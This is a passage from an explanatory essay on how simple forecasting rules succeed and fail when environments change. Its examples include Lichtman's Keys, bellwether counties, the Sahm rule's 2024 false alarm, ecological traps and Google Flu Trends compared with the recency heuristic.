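The 2024 forecast was much clearer. American University's *Harris or Trump?* (2024) reports that in September Lichtman had eight keys true and three false, with two foreign policy keys still open. Even if both had turned out false, only five keys would have been false, and the forecast would still have been a win for Kamala Harris. By election day Harris held nine keys, according to Fox News (2024). Trump won both the Electoral College and the popular vote, so the forecast was wrong on either criterion.

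Lichtman admitted the error but did not blame the Keys. In Scripps News' *Allan Lichtman analyzes where his 'keys to the White House' went wrong*, he said that nobody can change a model on the fly because of one failure. He pointed instead to developments he considered new or newly severe. Democrats had publicly attacked their own sitting president, Joe Biden, who withdrew after winning the primaries. Disinformation had spread on an unprecedented scale, and Trump's campaign had exploited xenophobia, misogyny and racism. He thought all this called into question the premise that voters are rational and pragmatic.

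Suppose the Keys are right either 95% of the time or 75% of the time, the second being roughly what an informed observer might manage. Each hit is 0.95/0.75, or about 1.27, times as likely if the rate is 95%. Each miss is 0.25/0.05, or 5, times as likely if the rate is 75%. One miss therefore cancels the evidence from about seven hits.

| Record | Which view the evidence favours |
|---|---|
| 10 hits | 95% view, by about 11 to 1 |
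| 10 hits, 1 miss | 95% view, by about 2 to 1 |
| 9 hits, 2 misses | 75% view, by about 3 to 1 |

The last row gives the record from 1984 to 2024 if the Keys have a single criterion throughout. This is why the argument over 2016, though about one election, matters more than it might seem.

Lichtman is right that rebuilding the rule around 2024 would be a mistake. Adding a fourteenth key for parties that turn on their own president would be overfitting. But we can trust a rule less without changing it. His explanation, if correct, is a reason to trust this one less, because elections among pragmatic voters would then be a poor guide to elections among today's voters. It is also possible that nothing had changed and the miss was chance, since a rule that is right 90% of the time has a 69% chance of missing at least once in eleven elections.

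It will take a long time to tell these explanations apart, because there is only one election every four years. The National's *Famous election predictor Allan Lichtman makes US midterm forecast* (2026) reports that Lichtman has so far largely avoided predicting the 2028 race.

### Bellwether counties

Some American counties are known as bellwethers because they regularly vote for the winner of presidential elections, and reporters visit them before elections to find out how the country will vote. In the ten presidential elections from 1980 to 2016, 19 of about 3,100 counties chose the winner every time. In 2020, 18 of the 19 voted for Trump, who lost. One of them, Valencia County in New Mexico, had voted for every winner since 1952. The only one to choose Biden was Clallam County in Washington State, and its run ended in 2024, when it voted for Harris.

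If counties voted by coin flip, about three of them would have perfect records over ten elections. In fact 19 did, because counties tend to move with the country. Coin flips would have picked the winner in about half of those 19 counties in 2020, so regression to the mean cannot by itself explain why they did worse than that.

The rest of the explanation is that a county had to have voted for Trump in 2016 to be on the list, and few counties change party from one election to the next. Of the roughly 2,600 counties that Trump carried in 2016, only about 60 went to Biden in 2020. The bellwethers behaved much like other Trump counties. They also failed together, so their 19 perfect records were always weaker evidence than 19 independent records would have been.

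### Rules that always say no

A rule can also score very highly without any selection and still be useless. "Heuristics That Almost Always Work", a 2022 essay by the American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, describes such rules. In it, a security guard at a pillow shop stops checking noises at night because it has always been the wind. He is right 99.9% of the time, but a rock with "there are no robbers" written on it would do the job equally well. The essay also describes a doctor who tells every patient that it is nothing serious and a futurist who dismisses every new technology.

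Alexander thinks such experts do harm beyond their wasted salaries. Someone who already believes that a disaster is 99.9% unlikely may consult several experts, hear them all agree, and become 99.999% sure. If the experts were only using the same heuristic, their agreement should not have made that person more confident.

Institutions may also promote the people who rely on such rules. Alexander imagines an island whose volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting in any year. The queen punishes honest volcanologists when they raise false alarms and promotes their rivals, who always say that the volcano is not erupting. Someone who says this every year has a 97% chance of never being wrong in a 30-year career. When the volcano erupts after five centuries, only such advisers are left.

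### What accuracy leaves out

In Alexander's examples, a rule's record is its share of correct answers, which is a poor measure when the event is rare. If 100 of 100,000 cases (0.1%) are positive, meaning that the event occurs, "always say no" is right in the other 99,900 and scores 99.9%. A detector that catches 80% of positive cases (its sensitivity) and raises a false alarm in 2% of negative ones gets 80 positives and 97,902 negatives right. It scores 98.0%, lower than "always say no", which catches no positive cases.

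If the share of positive cases rises to 5%, "always say no" is right 95.0% of the time. Out of 100,000 cases, the detector gets 4,000 positives and 93,100 negatives right, or 97.1%. The ranking reverses when about 2.4% of cases are positive, even though neither rule has changed, because above that point the detector catches more positives than it raises false alarms.

| Measure | Always no (0.1% positive) | Detector (0.1% positive) | Always no (5% positive) | Detector (5% positive) |
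|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 99.9% | 98.0% | 95.0% | 97.1% |
| Sensitivity | 0% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 89% | 50% | 89% |
| Alarms that are correct | none raised | 3.8% | none raised | 68% |

Sensitivity reveals the first rule's flaw. So does balanced accuracy, the average of a rule's accuracy on positive cases and its accuracy on negative cases, which is 50% for any rule that always returns the same answer. But each measure has the same value in the two settings, so neither shows that when positives are rare, the detector would raise about 25 false alarms for every case it caught.

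Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If 0.1% of cases are positive, the detector is worth using only if a missed case does more than 25 times as much harm as a false alarm. If 5% are positive, it is worth using even if a missed case does only half as much harm as a false alarm.

*Rock is Strong*, by thezvi, is the longest reply to Alexander, and it weighs the harm of missing rare events against the harm of guarding against them. thezvi estimates that Alexander's doctor sees 160,000 patients in a career and misses three cancers, one of which nobody could have cured. That is one preventable death per 80,000 patients, to weigh against all the needless tests and treatments that a more anxious doctor would have ordered. Similarly, if a hurricane warning means only a 2% chance of a hurricane, it may not be worth cancelling a voyage, and a forecaster who ignores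 such warnings may be helping the port.

But a rule that is almost always right can still fail too often. A former lifeguard, commenting on the reply, calculated that someone was in trouble in only about one check in 100,000. A lifeguard who assumed everyone was safe without looking would be right about 99.999% of the time, but children would drown.

Thezvi also doubts that Alexander's experts are useless. A guard deters thieves and satisfies the insurer just by being there, which a rock can't do. In the volcano example, thezvi blames the queen, who said she wanted warnings and then punished people for giving them. She could instead work out how often to expect warnings and become suspicious when none come. Or she could occasionally have someone dump strange-smelling material by the crater and see who reports it. These tests would supply the positive cases needed to estimate sensitivity when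 the record has none.

Thezvi's objection about the futurist is only partly right. Thezvi argues that anyone who gives every great change a probability of almost zero will see their Brier score explode as soon as one happens. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, so the squared gap for a single forecast is at most 1. If one event in 1,000 happens, a forecaster who always says 0% scores 0.001000, which is negligibly worse than the 0.000999 scored by one who always says 0.1%. The logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, does penalize the futurist as thezvi describes, and the penalty is infinite if something happens after being given 0%.

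Thezvi argues more convincingly that the events are not that rare. Countries do fall into dictatorship and new technologies do spread, so a forecaster who always said no would probably be right much less than 99.9% of the time.

### The turkey

When a failure has never happened, any measure that depends on past failures gives no information about its risk, and people may take the length of the good run as their evidence. Gigerenzer's *Risk Savvy* (2014) illustrates the danger with a turkey. On the first day of the turkey's life, a man approaches. The turkey fears that he will kill it, but he feeds it. He feeds it again the next day and the day after.

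The turkey could estimate its chances with a rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If something has happened on each of n occasions, the probability that it will happen again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The rule follows if the event has the same unknown probability on every occasion, the occasions are independent, and every value of that probability was equally plausible at the start. After one feeding, the turkey puts its chance of being fed the next day at 2/3. After ten feedings the estimate is 92%, and after a hundred, on the day before the farmer slaughters the turkey for Thanksgiving, it is 99%.

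Anyone whose confidence rises with each success will be most confident just before the first failure, so the turkey's peak confidence on its last evening does not by itself show a mistake. The islanders' confidence on Alexander's island also peaks just before the eruption, but it is about right. After 500 quiet years, Laplace's rule gives a 99.8% chance of another quiet year, and the true chance is 99.9%.

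The turkey wrongly assumes that every day is alike. The farmer had always planned to kill it at Thanksgiving, so the arrangement did not change on the last day. The turkey had seen only the feeding part of it. Lenders who inferred before 2008 that American house prices would keep rising made a similar mistake. But thezvi suspects that some bankers relied on a different rule, that the government would rescue them if prices fell.

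A farmer who intends to slaughter a turkey in November feeds it every day until then, and so does one who intends to keep it as a pet. A hundred feedings are therefore not evidence for either plan over the other. More feedings would not have helped the turkey, which needed to know what had happened to last year's flock.

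## When a cue stops predicting

The farmer's plan for the turkey never changed, but other environments do change after people have tested a rule in them. How much worse the rule then performs depends on which cue has stopped predicting and how many decisions are based on that cue.

### How a broken cue affects a rule

Take-the-best settles each case with a single cue, so its accuracy is a simple sum:

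accuracy = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + sₖaₖ + g/2

Here s₁ is the share of all cases that the first cue decides, and a₁ is the share of those cases in which it is right. Each of the other cues has a term of the same form. In a share g of cases, no cue distinguishes between the options, so the person guesses and is right half the time. For every cue after the first, a can differ from the cue's validity, because validity also covers cases that an earlier cue has settled.

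A traveller might use three cues to judge which of two hotels is quieter. The first cue decides 50% of the cases and is right in 90% of them. The second decides 30% and is right in 80% of them, and the third decides 10% and is right in 70% of them. The traveller guesses in the remaining 10%, so overall accuracy is 45 + 24 + 7 + 5 = 81%. If the third cue becomes worthless, and so is right only half the time, accuracy falls by 2 percentage points, compared with 20 if the first cue becomes worthless.

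A rule's accuracy can also fall without any cue becoming less accurate, as with the estate agent's garages. Suppose the first cue decides only 10% of the cases because nearly all hotels now have that feature. If the later cues and guessing decide the remaining cases in the same proportions as before, the traveller is right 73.8% of the time.

A broken cue affects tallying differently. If three cues distinguish between the options in every case, are right 90%, 75% and 60% of the time, and err independently, take-the-best uses only the first cue and scores 90%. Tallying is right whenever at least two cues are right. All three are right in 40.5% of cases, only the third is wrong in 27%, only the second in 13.5% and only the first in 4.5%, so tallying scores 85.5%.

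| What happens to the cues | Take-the-best | Tallying |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 90% | 85.5% |
| Second cue falls to 50% | 90% | 75% |
| First cue falls to 50% | 50% | 67.5% |
| First and second cues fall to 50% | 50% | 55% |
| First cue falls to 10% | 10% | 49.5% |

The first cue affects the tally only when the other two disagree, which happens in 45% of cases. Tallying therefore loses 0.45 percentage points of accuracy for every point that the first cue loses, while take-the-best loses a full point. Once the first cue is right less than about 82% of the time, tallying is more accurate. But take-the-best is unaffected if the second cue fails, because in this example it never uses that cue. Someone who noticed that the first cue had failed could start with the second one and be right 75% of the time, although people are often slow to switch.

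Tallying gives much less protection if one change in the environment ruins several cues at once, as the fourth row of the table shows. A rule with only one cue has no protection. Two well-known examples are the recognition heuristic, when people use it to pick shares, and the Sahm rule, which signals recessions.

### Picking shares by name

In 1999 Borges, Goldstein, Ortmann and Gigerenzer reported that choosing shares by name recognition could beat the stock market. They had asked business graduates and other people, in the United States and Germany, which of the largest companies on the New York and Frankfurt exchanges they had heard of. They then followed the share prices for six months from December 1996. The four groups and two markets gave eight comparisons between the most recognised shares and the market index. The recognised shares did better in six, all except the two American groups'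 choices of American shares.

The financial press took an interest in the result because many economists believe that no simple strategy can consistently beat the index. Borges and colleagues suggested that size, prestige and market share might make a company both well known and profitable. Someone who knows few companies would know only the most successful ones, which would explain why people did best with foreign shares.

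Boyd repeated the test in a falling market and published the results in 2001. This time recognition did not beat the market. The falling market is one possible reason, but Boyd asked American students about American shares, and Americans had also done badly with American shares in the first study. Boyd also wondered whether the companies students recognise differ from those other people recognise.

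Andersson and Rakow (2007), in *Now you see it now you don't*, ran a much larger test, with four studies of 319 students in seven samples from Britain, Sweden and Austria. For each student they built a portfolio with equal amounts of every share the student recognised, and compared its return with the average return of all the shares on the list. The results after two months varied widely.

| Start | Students | Shares | Portfolios that beat the average |
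|---|---|---|---|
| October 2002 | 53 in Britain | Italian | 7 of 53 |
| October 2003 | 52 in Britain, 15 in Sweden | British, Swedish, Italian | 4 of 67 |
| April 2004 | 70 in Britain, 78 in Austria, 36 in Sweden | Austrian, Swedish, German | 143 of 184 |
| November 2004 | 15 in Sweden | British, Swedish, Italian | 0 of 15 |

The third study on its own would have supported buying shares that people recognised, while the second would have supported buying shares they didn't. Across all the studies, 48% of the portfolios beat the average after two months, 55% after six months and 47% after a year. Once Andersson and Rakow included dividends, the figures fell to 32%, 47% and 43%. They also found no sign that people who recognised fewer companies did consistently better or worse.

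The use of students doesn't explain the failure either. In a follow-up survey, Andersson and Rakow asked 88 students and 80 other people about 114 companies. The students recognised fewer names, but the companies best known to one group were also best known to the other, with a correlation of 0.95.

### A changed market or a lucky start

The replications may have failed because recognition predicted returns in 1996 but later stopped doing so, or because it never predicted them and the first result was luck.

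The evidence conflicts on whether the direction of the market explains the change. Recognition did well in the first study, when prices were rising, and badly in Boyd's, when they were falling. Andersson and Rakow found the opposite pattern in 22 comparisons over periods of up to 18 months. The market had risen in nine of the ten comparisons where recognition did worse than average, and had fallen in eight of the twelve where it did better. Many of these comparisons overlap, so the pattern may be an accident. Even if it is real, it cannot explain why recognition succeeded in the rising market of 1996–97.

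Ortmann, who co-wrote the first study, suggested another change. Investors might have read about the strategy and bought well-known shares until the advantage was gone. Andersson and Rakow reply that this explanation seems impossible to refute and would require several European markets to have adjusted. But researchers can test it with older prices, because if Ortmann is right, well-known companies should have beaten the index before 1999. Arbel and colleagues found in the early 1980s that shares with few investors did better than widely held ones, even among companies of the same size. This makes it less likely that well-known shares had a lasting advantage for investors to remove, though a 2002 study by Chen and colleagues pointed the other way.

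Luck could easily have produced the first result. If each of the eight comparisons were a coin flip, six or more would favour recognition about 14% of the time. The comparisons were also far from independent, because all four groups chose from the same two markets in the same six months and recognised many of the same companies. The wide swings in Andersson and Rakow's table show how easily a whole group of portfolios can win or lose together.

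The cue may also never have fitted the task. People hear more about large companies, as they do about rich universities, so recognition is probably a good guide to a company's size. But an investor needs to know which share price will rise, and the current price already reflects the company's size and success. The economist Robert Merton even predicted in 1987 that well-known shares would bring lower returns, because investors can buy only shares they know about, which pushes up the price of familiar ones.

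Luck is therefore the better explanation. Andersson and Rakow reach a similar view, although they allow that some irregular combination of conditions may have favoured recognition for a few months. A cue whose hit rate falls can seem to have stopped predicting when it was never valid.

### The Sahm rule

The Sahm rule is a better candidate for a cue that worked and then failed. In the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research decides when recessions began and ended, but it may take a year to announce a start. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed a faster method in 2019 because she wanted the government to send people money automatically once a recession started.

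The rule uses only the unemployment rate:

indicator = average rate over the latest three months − lowest three-month average in the previous twelve months

If the indicator reaches 0.5 percentage points, a recession has probably begun. Sahm explained to Krugman (2025) in *An Interview With Claudia Sahm* that a rise in unemployment tends to feed on itself. People who lose their jobs, or fear that they will, spend less, and businesses then lay off more workers. Even in mild recessions, the unemployment rate eventually rises by much more than the half-point threshold.

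Michaillat and Saez (2024), in *Has the Recession Started?*, found that the rule detected all nine recessions from 1960 to 2022, on average 2.1 months after they began, with no false alarms. The Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024) also counts nine out of nine, but reports a false alarm in November 1976. Rounding can cause such differences. Michaillat and Saez used exact unemployment rates, whereas the standard indicator uses rates rounded to one decimal place.

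Most of this record comes from fitting the rule to known cases. Michaillat and Saez explain that 0.5 is the lowest threshold that avoids false alarms in the period, and in June 2003 the indicator reached that level without a recession. Eight of the nine recessions had already happened when Sahm published the rule. The only later one was the pandemic recession of 2020, when unemployment rose so fast that almost any threshold would have detected it.

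The rule does much worse in other periods and places. In 1959 the indicator reached 0.6 without a recession. It rose to about 4 points in 1934, again without a recession, but never got above 1.5 in the recession of 1990, so no threshold can classify both cases correctly. *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* (2026) reports that the indicator also performs poorly in Japan. Sahm herself has said that the threshold comes from American experience and might not suit countries with different safety nets.

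### The alarm of 2024

On 2 August 2024 the US government reported that unemployment was 4.3% in July. It had been 4.0% in May and 4.1% in June, which made the three-month average 4.13%. The lowest three-month average of the previous year was 3.6%, so the indicator, which is the difference between the two, was 0.53. With unrounded rates, according to Michaillat and Saez, it was only 0.49 in July but reached 0.54 in August. Rounding therefore brought the alarm forward by at most a month.

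Sahm was live on the radio when the figures came out, and she told listeners that her rule implied a recession, "but Sahm says we're not" (Marketplace, 2024). Household incomes were still growing, and consumers and businesses were still spending. In *This recession indicator is flashing red* (Daniel, 2024), she pointed to the supply of labour. Some of the many people who had left the labour force during the pandemic were returning, and immigrants were arriving. In July alone, 420,000 people joined the labour force.

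The unemployment rate counts people who are looking for work, whatever the reason. Imagine a town with 1,000 people in the labour force, 40 of whom are unemployed. If six workers lose their jobs, the rate rises from 4.0% to 4.6% and employment falls by six. If instead ten newcomers arrive looking for work and four of them find jobs, the rate also rises to about 4.6% (46 out of 1,010), but employment rises by four.

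Forecasters who explain away their own rule's signal deserve some suspicion. But Sahm had raised this objection before the rule signalled a national recession, in a column criticising people who applied it to individual states without asking why unemployment there was rising.

No recession followed. Sahm acknowledged this to Krugman in April 2025, saying that the rule had "some blind spots" and that the indicator had only just crossed the threshold. The San Francisco Fed's *Job-Finding Anomalies of the Current Expansion* (2026) treats January 2023 to January 2026 as a mature stage of the recovery from the 2020 recession. By November 2026 the unemployment rate was 4%, lower than when the rule was triggered, according to Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026). Weekly claims for unemployment benefits had just fallen to their lowest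 level since 1969.

The Federal Reserve began cutting interest rates in September 2024, which may have helped the economy. But the signal was still wrong, because the rule is supposed to detect a recession that has already started.

### Why the alarm was false

Later evidence supports only part of Sahm's account. The Congressional Research Service calculated in August 2024 that almost two-thirds of the increase in unemployment over the previous year came from people who had lost their jobs, many of them because they were temporarily laid off or their job had ended. Only about a third came from people who had entered or re-entered the labour force.

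Immigration seems to have mattered even less. In the Cleveland Fed's *Immigration and the Unemployment Rate in 2023–2024* (2026), Hernandez Martinez and Panzitta used people without US citizenship as a proxy for immigrants. They found that unemployed non-citizens normally find work faster than unemployed citizens, so a larger non-citizen share should lower the unemployment rate. They also calculated that unemployment, which rose 0.6 percentage points, would have been at most 0.08 points lower if the non-citizen share had stayed at its late-2022 level and non-citizens' movements in and out of work had changed in the same way as citizens'. The calculation leaves out citizens who returned to the labour force and any effect immigrants had on citizens' chances of finding work.

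According to the San Francisco Fed's *Assessing the Recent Rise in Unemployment* (2025), a fall in the share of unemployed people who found work was a dominant factor in the rise in unemployment. That share often falls at the start of a recession too, which is one reason the alarm was hard to dismiss at the time. Layoffs, however, were still below their pre-pandemic level. If employers hire less but lay off few people, unemployment can rise without the spiral of lost income and further layoffs that the rule depends on. This would explain the false alarm even if immigration had little to do with it.

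The slow hiring also differs from that of an ordinary downturn. The San Francisco Fed found that the share of unemployed people who found a job each month fell from 30% to 25% between January 2023 and January 2026. It fell by 30% among the college-educated, while people who had not finished high school became more likely to find work. From 2006 to 2009, it fell at every level of education. The researchers mention changes in the demand for skilled labour, including early effects of AI, as one possible cause, but do not settle on an explanation.

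Adding a second cue did not prevent the error. Michaillat and Saez's rule also uses job vacancies. It measures how far unemployment has risen from its recent low and how far vacancies have fallen from their recent high, and takes the smaller figure. Under the rule, a recession may have started when this figure reaches 0.3 points, and certainly has when it reaches 0.8. With the lower threshold, the rule had identified all 15 recessions from 1929 to 2022 without a false alarm. The figure crossed that threshold in spring 2024, before the Sahm rule was triggered, and in August the two economists put the probability of a recession at 48%.

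The 0.3 threshold lost its perfect record, although a forecast of 48% is not refuted when the event doesn't happen. One likely reason is that the pandemic had disturbed both cues, and two cues protect against error only if one can be right when the other is wrong. The pandemic left employers with exceptionally many vacancies and exceptionally few people looking for work. As conditions returned to normal, vacancies fell and unemployment rose, just as they do in a recession.

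The false alarm could have occurred even if nothing had changed. The threshold was set at about the highest level the indicator had reached during the eight expansions between 1961 and 2020. A ninth expansion just like the others would have a one-in-nine chance of producing the highest reading of all. The case for a real change depends on the evidence about hiring, which is independent of the rule's failure.

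Sahm seems to think that the change has lasted. Pringle (2026), in *I just don't have a good feeling about this*, reports that the indicator stood at 0.35 in January 2026, well below the threshold. Sahm nevertheless warned policymakers not to rely on it too heavily. She now worried that a labour market with few layoffs and little hiring could hurt people looking for work without the indicator ever reaching its threshold. The same change in hiring could therefore cause a false alarm in one year and false reassurance in another.

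### Ecological traps

In these examples the broken cue became uninformative. A cue can also reverse and lead to choices that are worse than guessing, as in the last row of the table of cues. Biologists have studied this in animals as ecological traps. An animal is in an ecological trap if it prefers a habitat where it survives or breeds less well than it would in another within reach. This usually happens because people have changed the environment so that a cue that used to indicate good habitat now indicates bad habitat.

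Mayflies and many other insects that lay eggs in water find it by the light it reflects. Water polarises this light horizontally, meaning that its waves vibrate mostly in one direction. Until recently, hardly anything else in the landscape did this as strongly. Gábor Horváth and colleagues reported in 2010 that solar panels can polarise reflected light almost completely, compared with about 30–70% for water. In their field experiments, mayflies, horseflies and other insects tried to lay eggs on the panels more often than on surfaces that polarised light less, including water. Eggs laid on the panels cannot develop. When the cells had white borders, which do not polarise light, the panels attracted 10 to 26 times fewer insects.

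An insect that chose at random between a pond and a panel would lose its eggs half the time. If ten insects chose the panel for every one that chose the pond, ten in eleven would lose their eggs. The panels are so dangerous because they have more of the feature that insects use to recognise water than water itself does. This resembles the extremal variant of Goodhart's law.

In other traps, the cue still marks the same places as before, but the places have become worse. Young African penguins swim long distances to find cool water rich in chlorophyll, a sign of the plankton that small fish eat. Off south-western Africa, overfishing and climate change have removed many of the fish but not the plankton. Richard Sherley and colleagues tracked young penguins from eight colonies by satellite and reported in 2017 that the birds still travelled to these waters, where few of them survived. The researchers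 estimated that the breeding population was about half what it would have been if the penguins had used undamaged areas.

That estimate comes from a population model, because researchers could not assign penguins to different seas. Aimee Weldon and Nick Haddad ran an experiment with indigo buntings, North American songbirds that like to nest where forest meets open land. They compared clearings of equal area, some of which had 50% more edge because of their shape. The buntings preferred the clearings with more edge, but pairs there raised significantly fewer young, probably because predators search along forest edges. Since the clearings were equally large, the 2005 study is unusually good evidence that the birds' preference led them to the worse site.

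### Outdated rules of thumb

People also inherit rules about food, weather and building, but through teaching. Kaaronen and colleagues argue in *Rules of thumb, from Holocene to Anthropocene* that such rules can become outdated as the climate and ecosystems change, which they call cultural mismatch.

Many traditional rules use one natural event to predict another. The Nlaka'pamux people of British Columbia know that soapberries are ready to pick when the wild roses bloom. People can follow this rule without knowing why it works, which makes it easy to teach, but they may then not know which conditions it depends on. Roses and soapberries presumably both respond to the warmth of the season. If a changing climate moves one of them forward by three weeks and the other by only one, the roses will still bloom every year, but people who rely on them will arrive two weeks too early or too late.

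A traditional rule in British Columbia uses the growth of stinging nettles as a sign that it is time to harvest seaweed. This cue may already be losing its reliability, as the Gitga'at people's seaweed harvest has been out of step with the weather since the late 1990s. Farmers in the Gunungkidul district of Java, who recognise the start of the rainy season by the buds of a wild yam, have also begun to doubt their traditional calendar.

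The clearest failures occur when people move and keep using cues they learned at home. In 1981 a group of Laotian refugees in Santa Rosa, California, checked wild mushrooms using a rule from home, that poisonous mushrooms turn boiled rice water red. The rule did not work on Californian mushrooms, and they ate poisonous ones. In Germany in 2015, refugees picked white mushrooms that looked like an edible kind they knew, but some of the ones they picked were destroying angels, one of the most poisonous species in the world. Many Finnish foragers avoid this danger by never picking white mushrooms.

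Kaaronen and colleagues treat migration as an analogy for environmental change, since in both cases people apply old rules in new conditions. The analogy is useful but imperfect, because a migrant's surroundings change all at once, while people who stay in one place may have years to notice that a rule is failing. Kaaronen and colleagues also describe their analysis as forward-looking and acknowledge that researchers have documented few cases of cultural mismatch so far.

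People have adjusted some rules as the climate changed. Traditional Chinese builders set a roof's slope by the ratio of its height to its span. Li and colleagues (2021) found that builders made roofs steeper in cold periods, when heavy snow could collapse a gently sloping roof, and flatter again in warm ones. Such adjustments can take years or decades, and they are easier when failures are visible and have an obvious cause, as when a roof collapses under snow.

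Rules also differ in how much they depend on the environment. The refugees' test with rice water depended on the chemistry of particular mushrooms. Finnish foragers have a rule to pick only mushrooms they can identify with certainty. They miss many edible ones this way, but the rule is much more likely to keep them safe in a forest with unfamiliar species.

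## When simple rules survive change better than complex ones

When a simple rule fails in a new environment, a complex method would not necessarily have done better. Complex methods also learn from past cases, and because they learn more from them, they can depend on more features of the old environment. A mushroom test based on the chemistry of forty Laotian species would have been no safer in California than the rice-water test.

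Katsikopoulos and colleagues argue that complex algorithms work well in fairly stable situations, such as chess or face recognition, while simple heuristics tend to do better when the future may differ from the past in unpredictable ways. They call this the unstable-world principle. Their main evidence comes from flu forecasts.

### Google Flu Trends

Every Friday, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the share of doctor visits in the previous week that were related to flu. Google's engineers tried to estimate the current week's share from what people were searching for on Google. They selected 45 of 50 million search terms and combined them in a formula fitted to data from 2003 to 2007. In a test on data from 2007 and 2008, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

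This was weaker evidence than it looked. A correlation shows only whether two series rise and fall together, so estimates of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with true values of 12, 13, 14 and 15. The test year also had the same pattern as the training years, with a lot of flu in winter and little in summer. With 50 million candidates, the engineers could easily find terms that matched this pattern, including some that people search for in winter for reasons unrelated to flu.

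Google Flu Trends missed the spread of swine flu in the summer of 2009. The engineers increased the number of search terms in the model to about 160. The new version overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, sometimes by more than 50%. They then asked whether the model was too simple, and revised it again in 2013 and 2014. Google closed the service in 2015.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Flu Trends with the recency heuristic, which in this case predicts that flu's share of visits this week will equal its share in the latest CDC report. They used every week from March 2007 to August 2015 for which Flu Trends estimates exist. Flu accounted for 1.8% of visits on average. The mean absolute error was 0.38 percentage points for Flu Trends and 0.20 for the heuristic. The heuristic was also closer in most weeks in each of the country's ten regions. The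 errors were similar in the period after the engineers' first update, at 0.38 and 0.19, so the summer of 2009 does not explain the gap.

A forecaster who used the heuristic in 2009 would have been only about a week behind the outbreak, because the heuristic does not depend on the season.

### What the flu result depends on

The two methods differed in their data as well as their complexity. The heuristic used the CDC's latest figure, whereas Google designed Flu Trends to infer flu from searches. Much of the heuristic's advantage may therefore have come from better data. *Reply to commentaries on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”* reports that other methods using the CDC's figures did about as well or slightly better.

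| Method | Error with final CDC figures | Error with first-release figures |
|---|---|---|
| Damped trend | 0.17 | – |
| Trend-recency | 0.19 | – |
| Recency | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Regression on the latest report | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Google Flu Trends | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Always predicting zero | 1.80 | 1.94 |

Trend-recency predicts that the latest change will repeat. If the last two reports were 2.0% and 2.5%, it predicts 3.0%, while recency predicts 2.5%. The damped trend adds only a fraction of the latest change. The researchers estimated this fraction as 0.44 from reports for 2004 to 2007, which gives a forecast of 2.72% in this example. The exact fraction hardly matters, since every value from 0 to 1 gave an error between 0.17 and 0.20.

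The CDC revises its figures after publishing them, and the original test used the final versions, which no forecaster would have had at the time. The last column uses the first-release figures instead, which were available for most of the weeks. With these, regression had a smaller average error than recency, possibly because a regression can allow for errors in the first figures. Flu Trends still came last among the serious methods.

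Not every simple rule is good at forecasting flu. Katsikopoulos and colleagues also tested the rule that each week's share will equal the share in the same week a year earlier. This rule is as simple as the recency heuristic, but it missed the swine flu and had an error of 0.73, almost twice that of Flu Trends.

### When the average jumps

Castle (2021), in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, argues that the recency heuristic did well because it is adaptable, not because it is simple. A forecasting model usually contains an estimate of the average level of a series and pulls its forecasts towards it. If the level changes and the forecaster does not notice, the forecasts are wrong in the same direction period after period. The recency heuristic misses the jump, but its forecast for the next period reflects the new level. One drawback Castle names is that the latest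 value contains random variation that will not recur.

We can work out when the benefit outweighs this drawback. Suppose a ferry carries m passengers a day on average, with a standard deviation of s, and the numbers on successive days have a correlation of r, which is less than 1. A forecaster who knows all this should start from the average and add part of yesterday's deviation from it:

forecast = m + r × (yesterday's number − m)

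While nothing changes, the expected squared error of this forecast is (1 − r²)s². The recency heuristic's is larger, at 2(1 − r)s². It is twice as large if successive days are unrelated (r = 0), but only about 5% larger if r is 0.9.

Now a housing estate opens near the pier and the average rises by d. Yesterday's number includes the whole increase, but the forecaster passes on only the fraction r of it, so the old model's forecasts are too low by (1 − r)d on average. The recency heuristic has no such bias once the first day is over. It therefore has the smaller expected squared error if

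2(1 − r)s² < (1 − r)²d² + (1 − r²)s²

Dividing both sides by 1 − r gives

2s² < (1 − r)d² + (1 + r)s²

and subtracting (1 + r)s² from both sides leaves

(1 − r)s² < (1 − r)d²

The factor 1 − r cancels, so recency has the smaller squared error if the jump d is larger than one standard deviation s, whatever the correlation r is. The correlation affects only the size of the difference between the two squared errors, which is (1 − r)²(d² − s²).

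If the ferry carried 100 passengers on average, with a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of 0.5, the old model's squared error was 75 and recency's was 100. If the average then rises by 20, the old model's error increases to 175, while recency's stays at 100. If the average rises by only 5, the old model's error is about 81, so it still predicts better than recency even though it is out of date.

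This calculation assumes that the old model uses the exact values of m and r. A real forecaster has to estimate them, which adds to the model's error, so recency can do better after smaller jumps. But recency does worse on every day before the jump. Over a long period, it is more accurate only if q × d² exceeds s², where q is the share of days on which the forecaster uses an outdated average. With a jump of two standard deviations, the average must be outdated on more than a quarter of all days. A forecaster who soon notices such jumps and corrects the average will do better with the model.

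### Growth and seasons

Recency is much less accurate when change is continuous. If the number of passengers grows by 5 a day, the daily forecast is always 5 too low, and if an epidemic doubles every week, the weekly forecast is only half the actual figure. Castle warns against using the heuristic in such periods and points out that a government cannot use it to predict the effect of a policy.

Trend-recency has no bias when growth is steady, but it is more sensitive to random variation than recency is. If the daily deviations from a steady trend are independent with standard deviation s, the expected squared error is 6s² for trend-recency and 2s² plus the squared daily growth for recency. Projecting the trend therefore improves the forecast only if the series grows by more than 2s a day. Damping is a compromise between the two rules, which may be why it did best on the flu data.

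A simple trend rule can still compete with experts at forecasting an epidemic. According to the published version of the *Reply to commentaries*, a forecaster in Austria used the largest trend between any two days of the latest week to predict Covid-19 cases, and was more accurate than the government's advisory team, which combined several kinds of epidemiological model.

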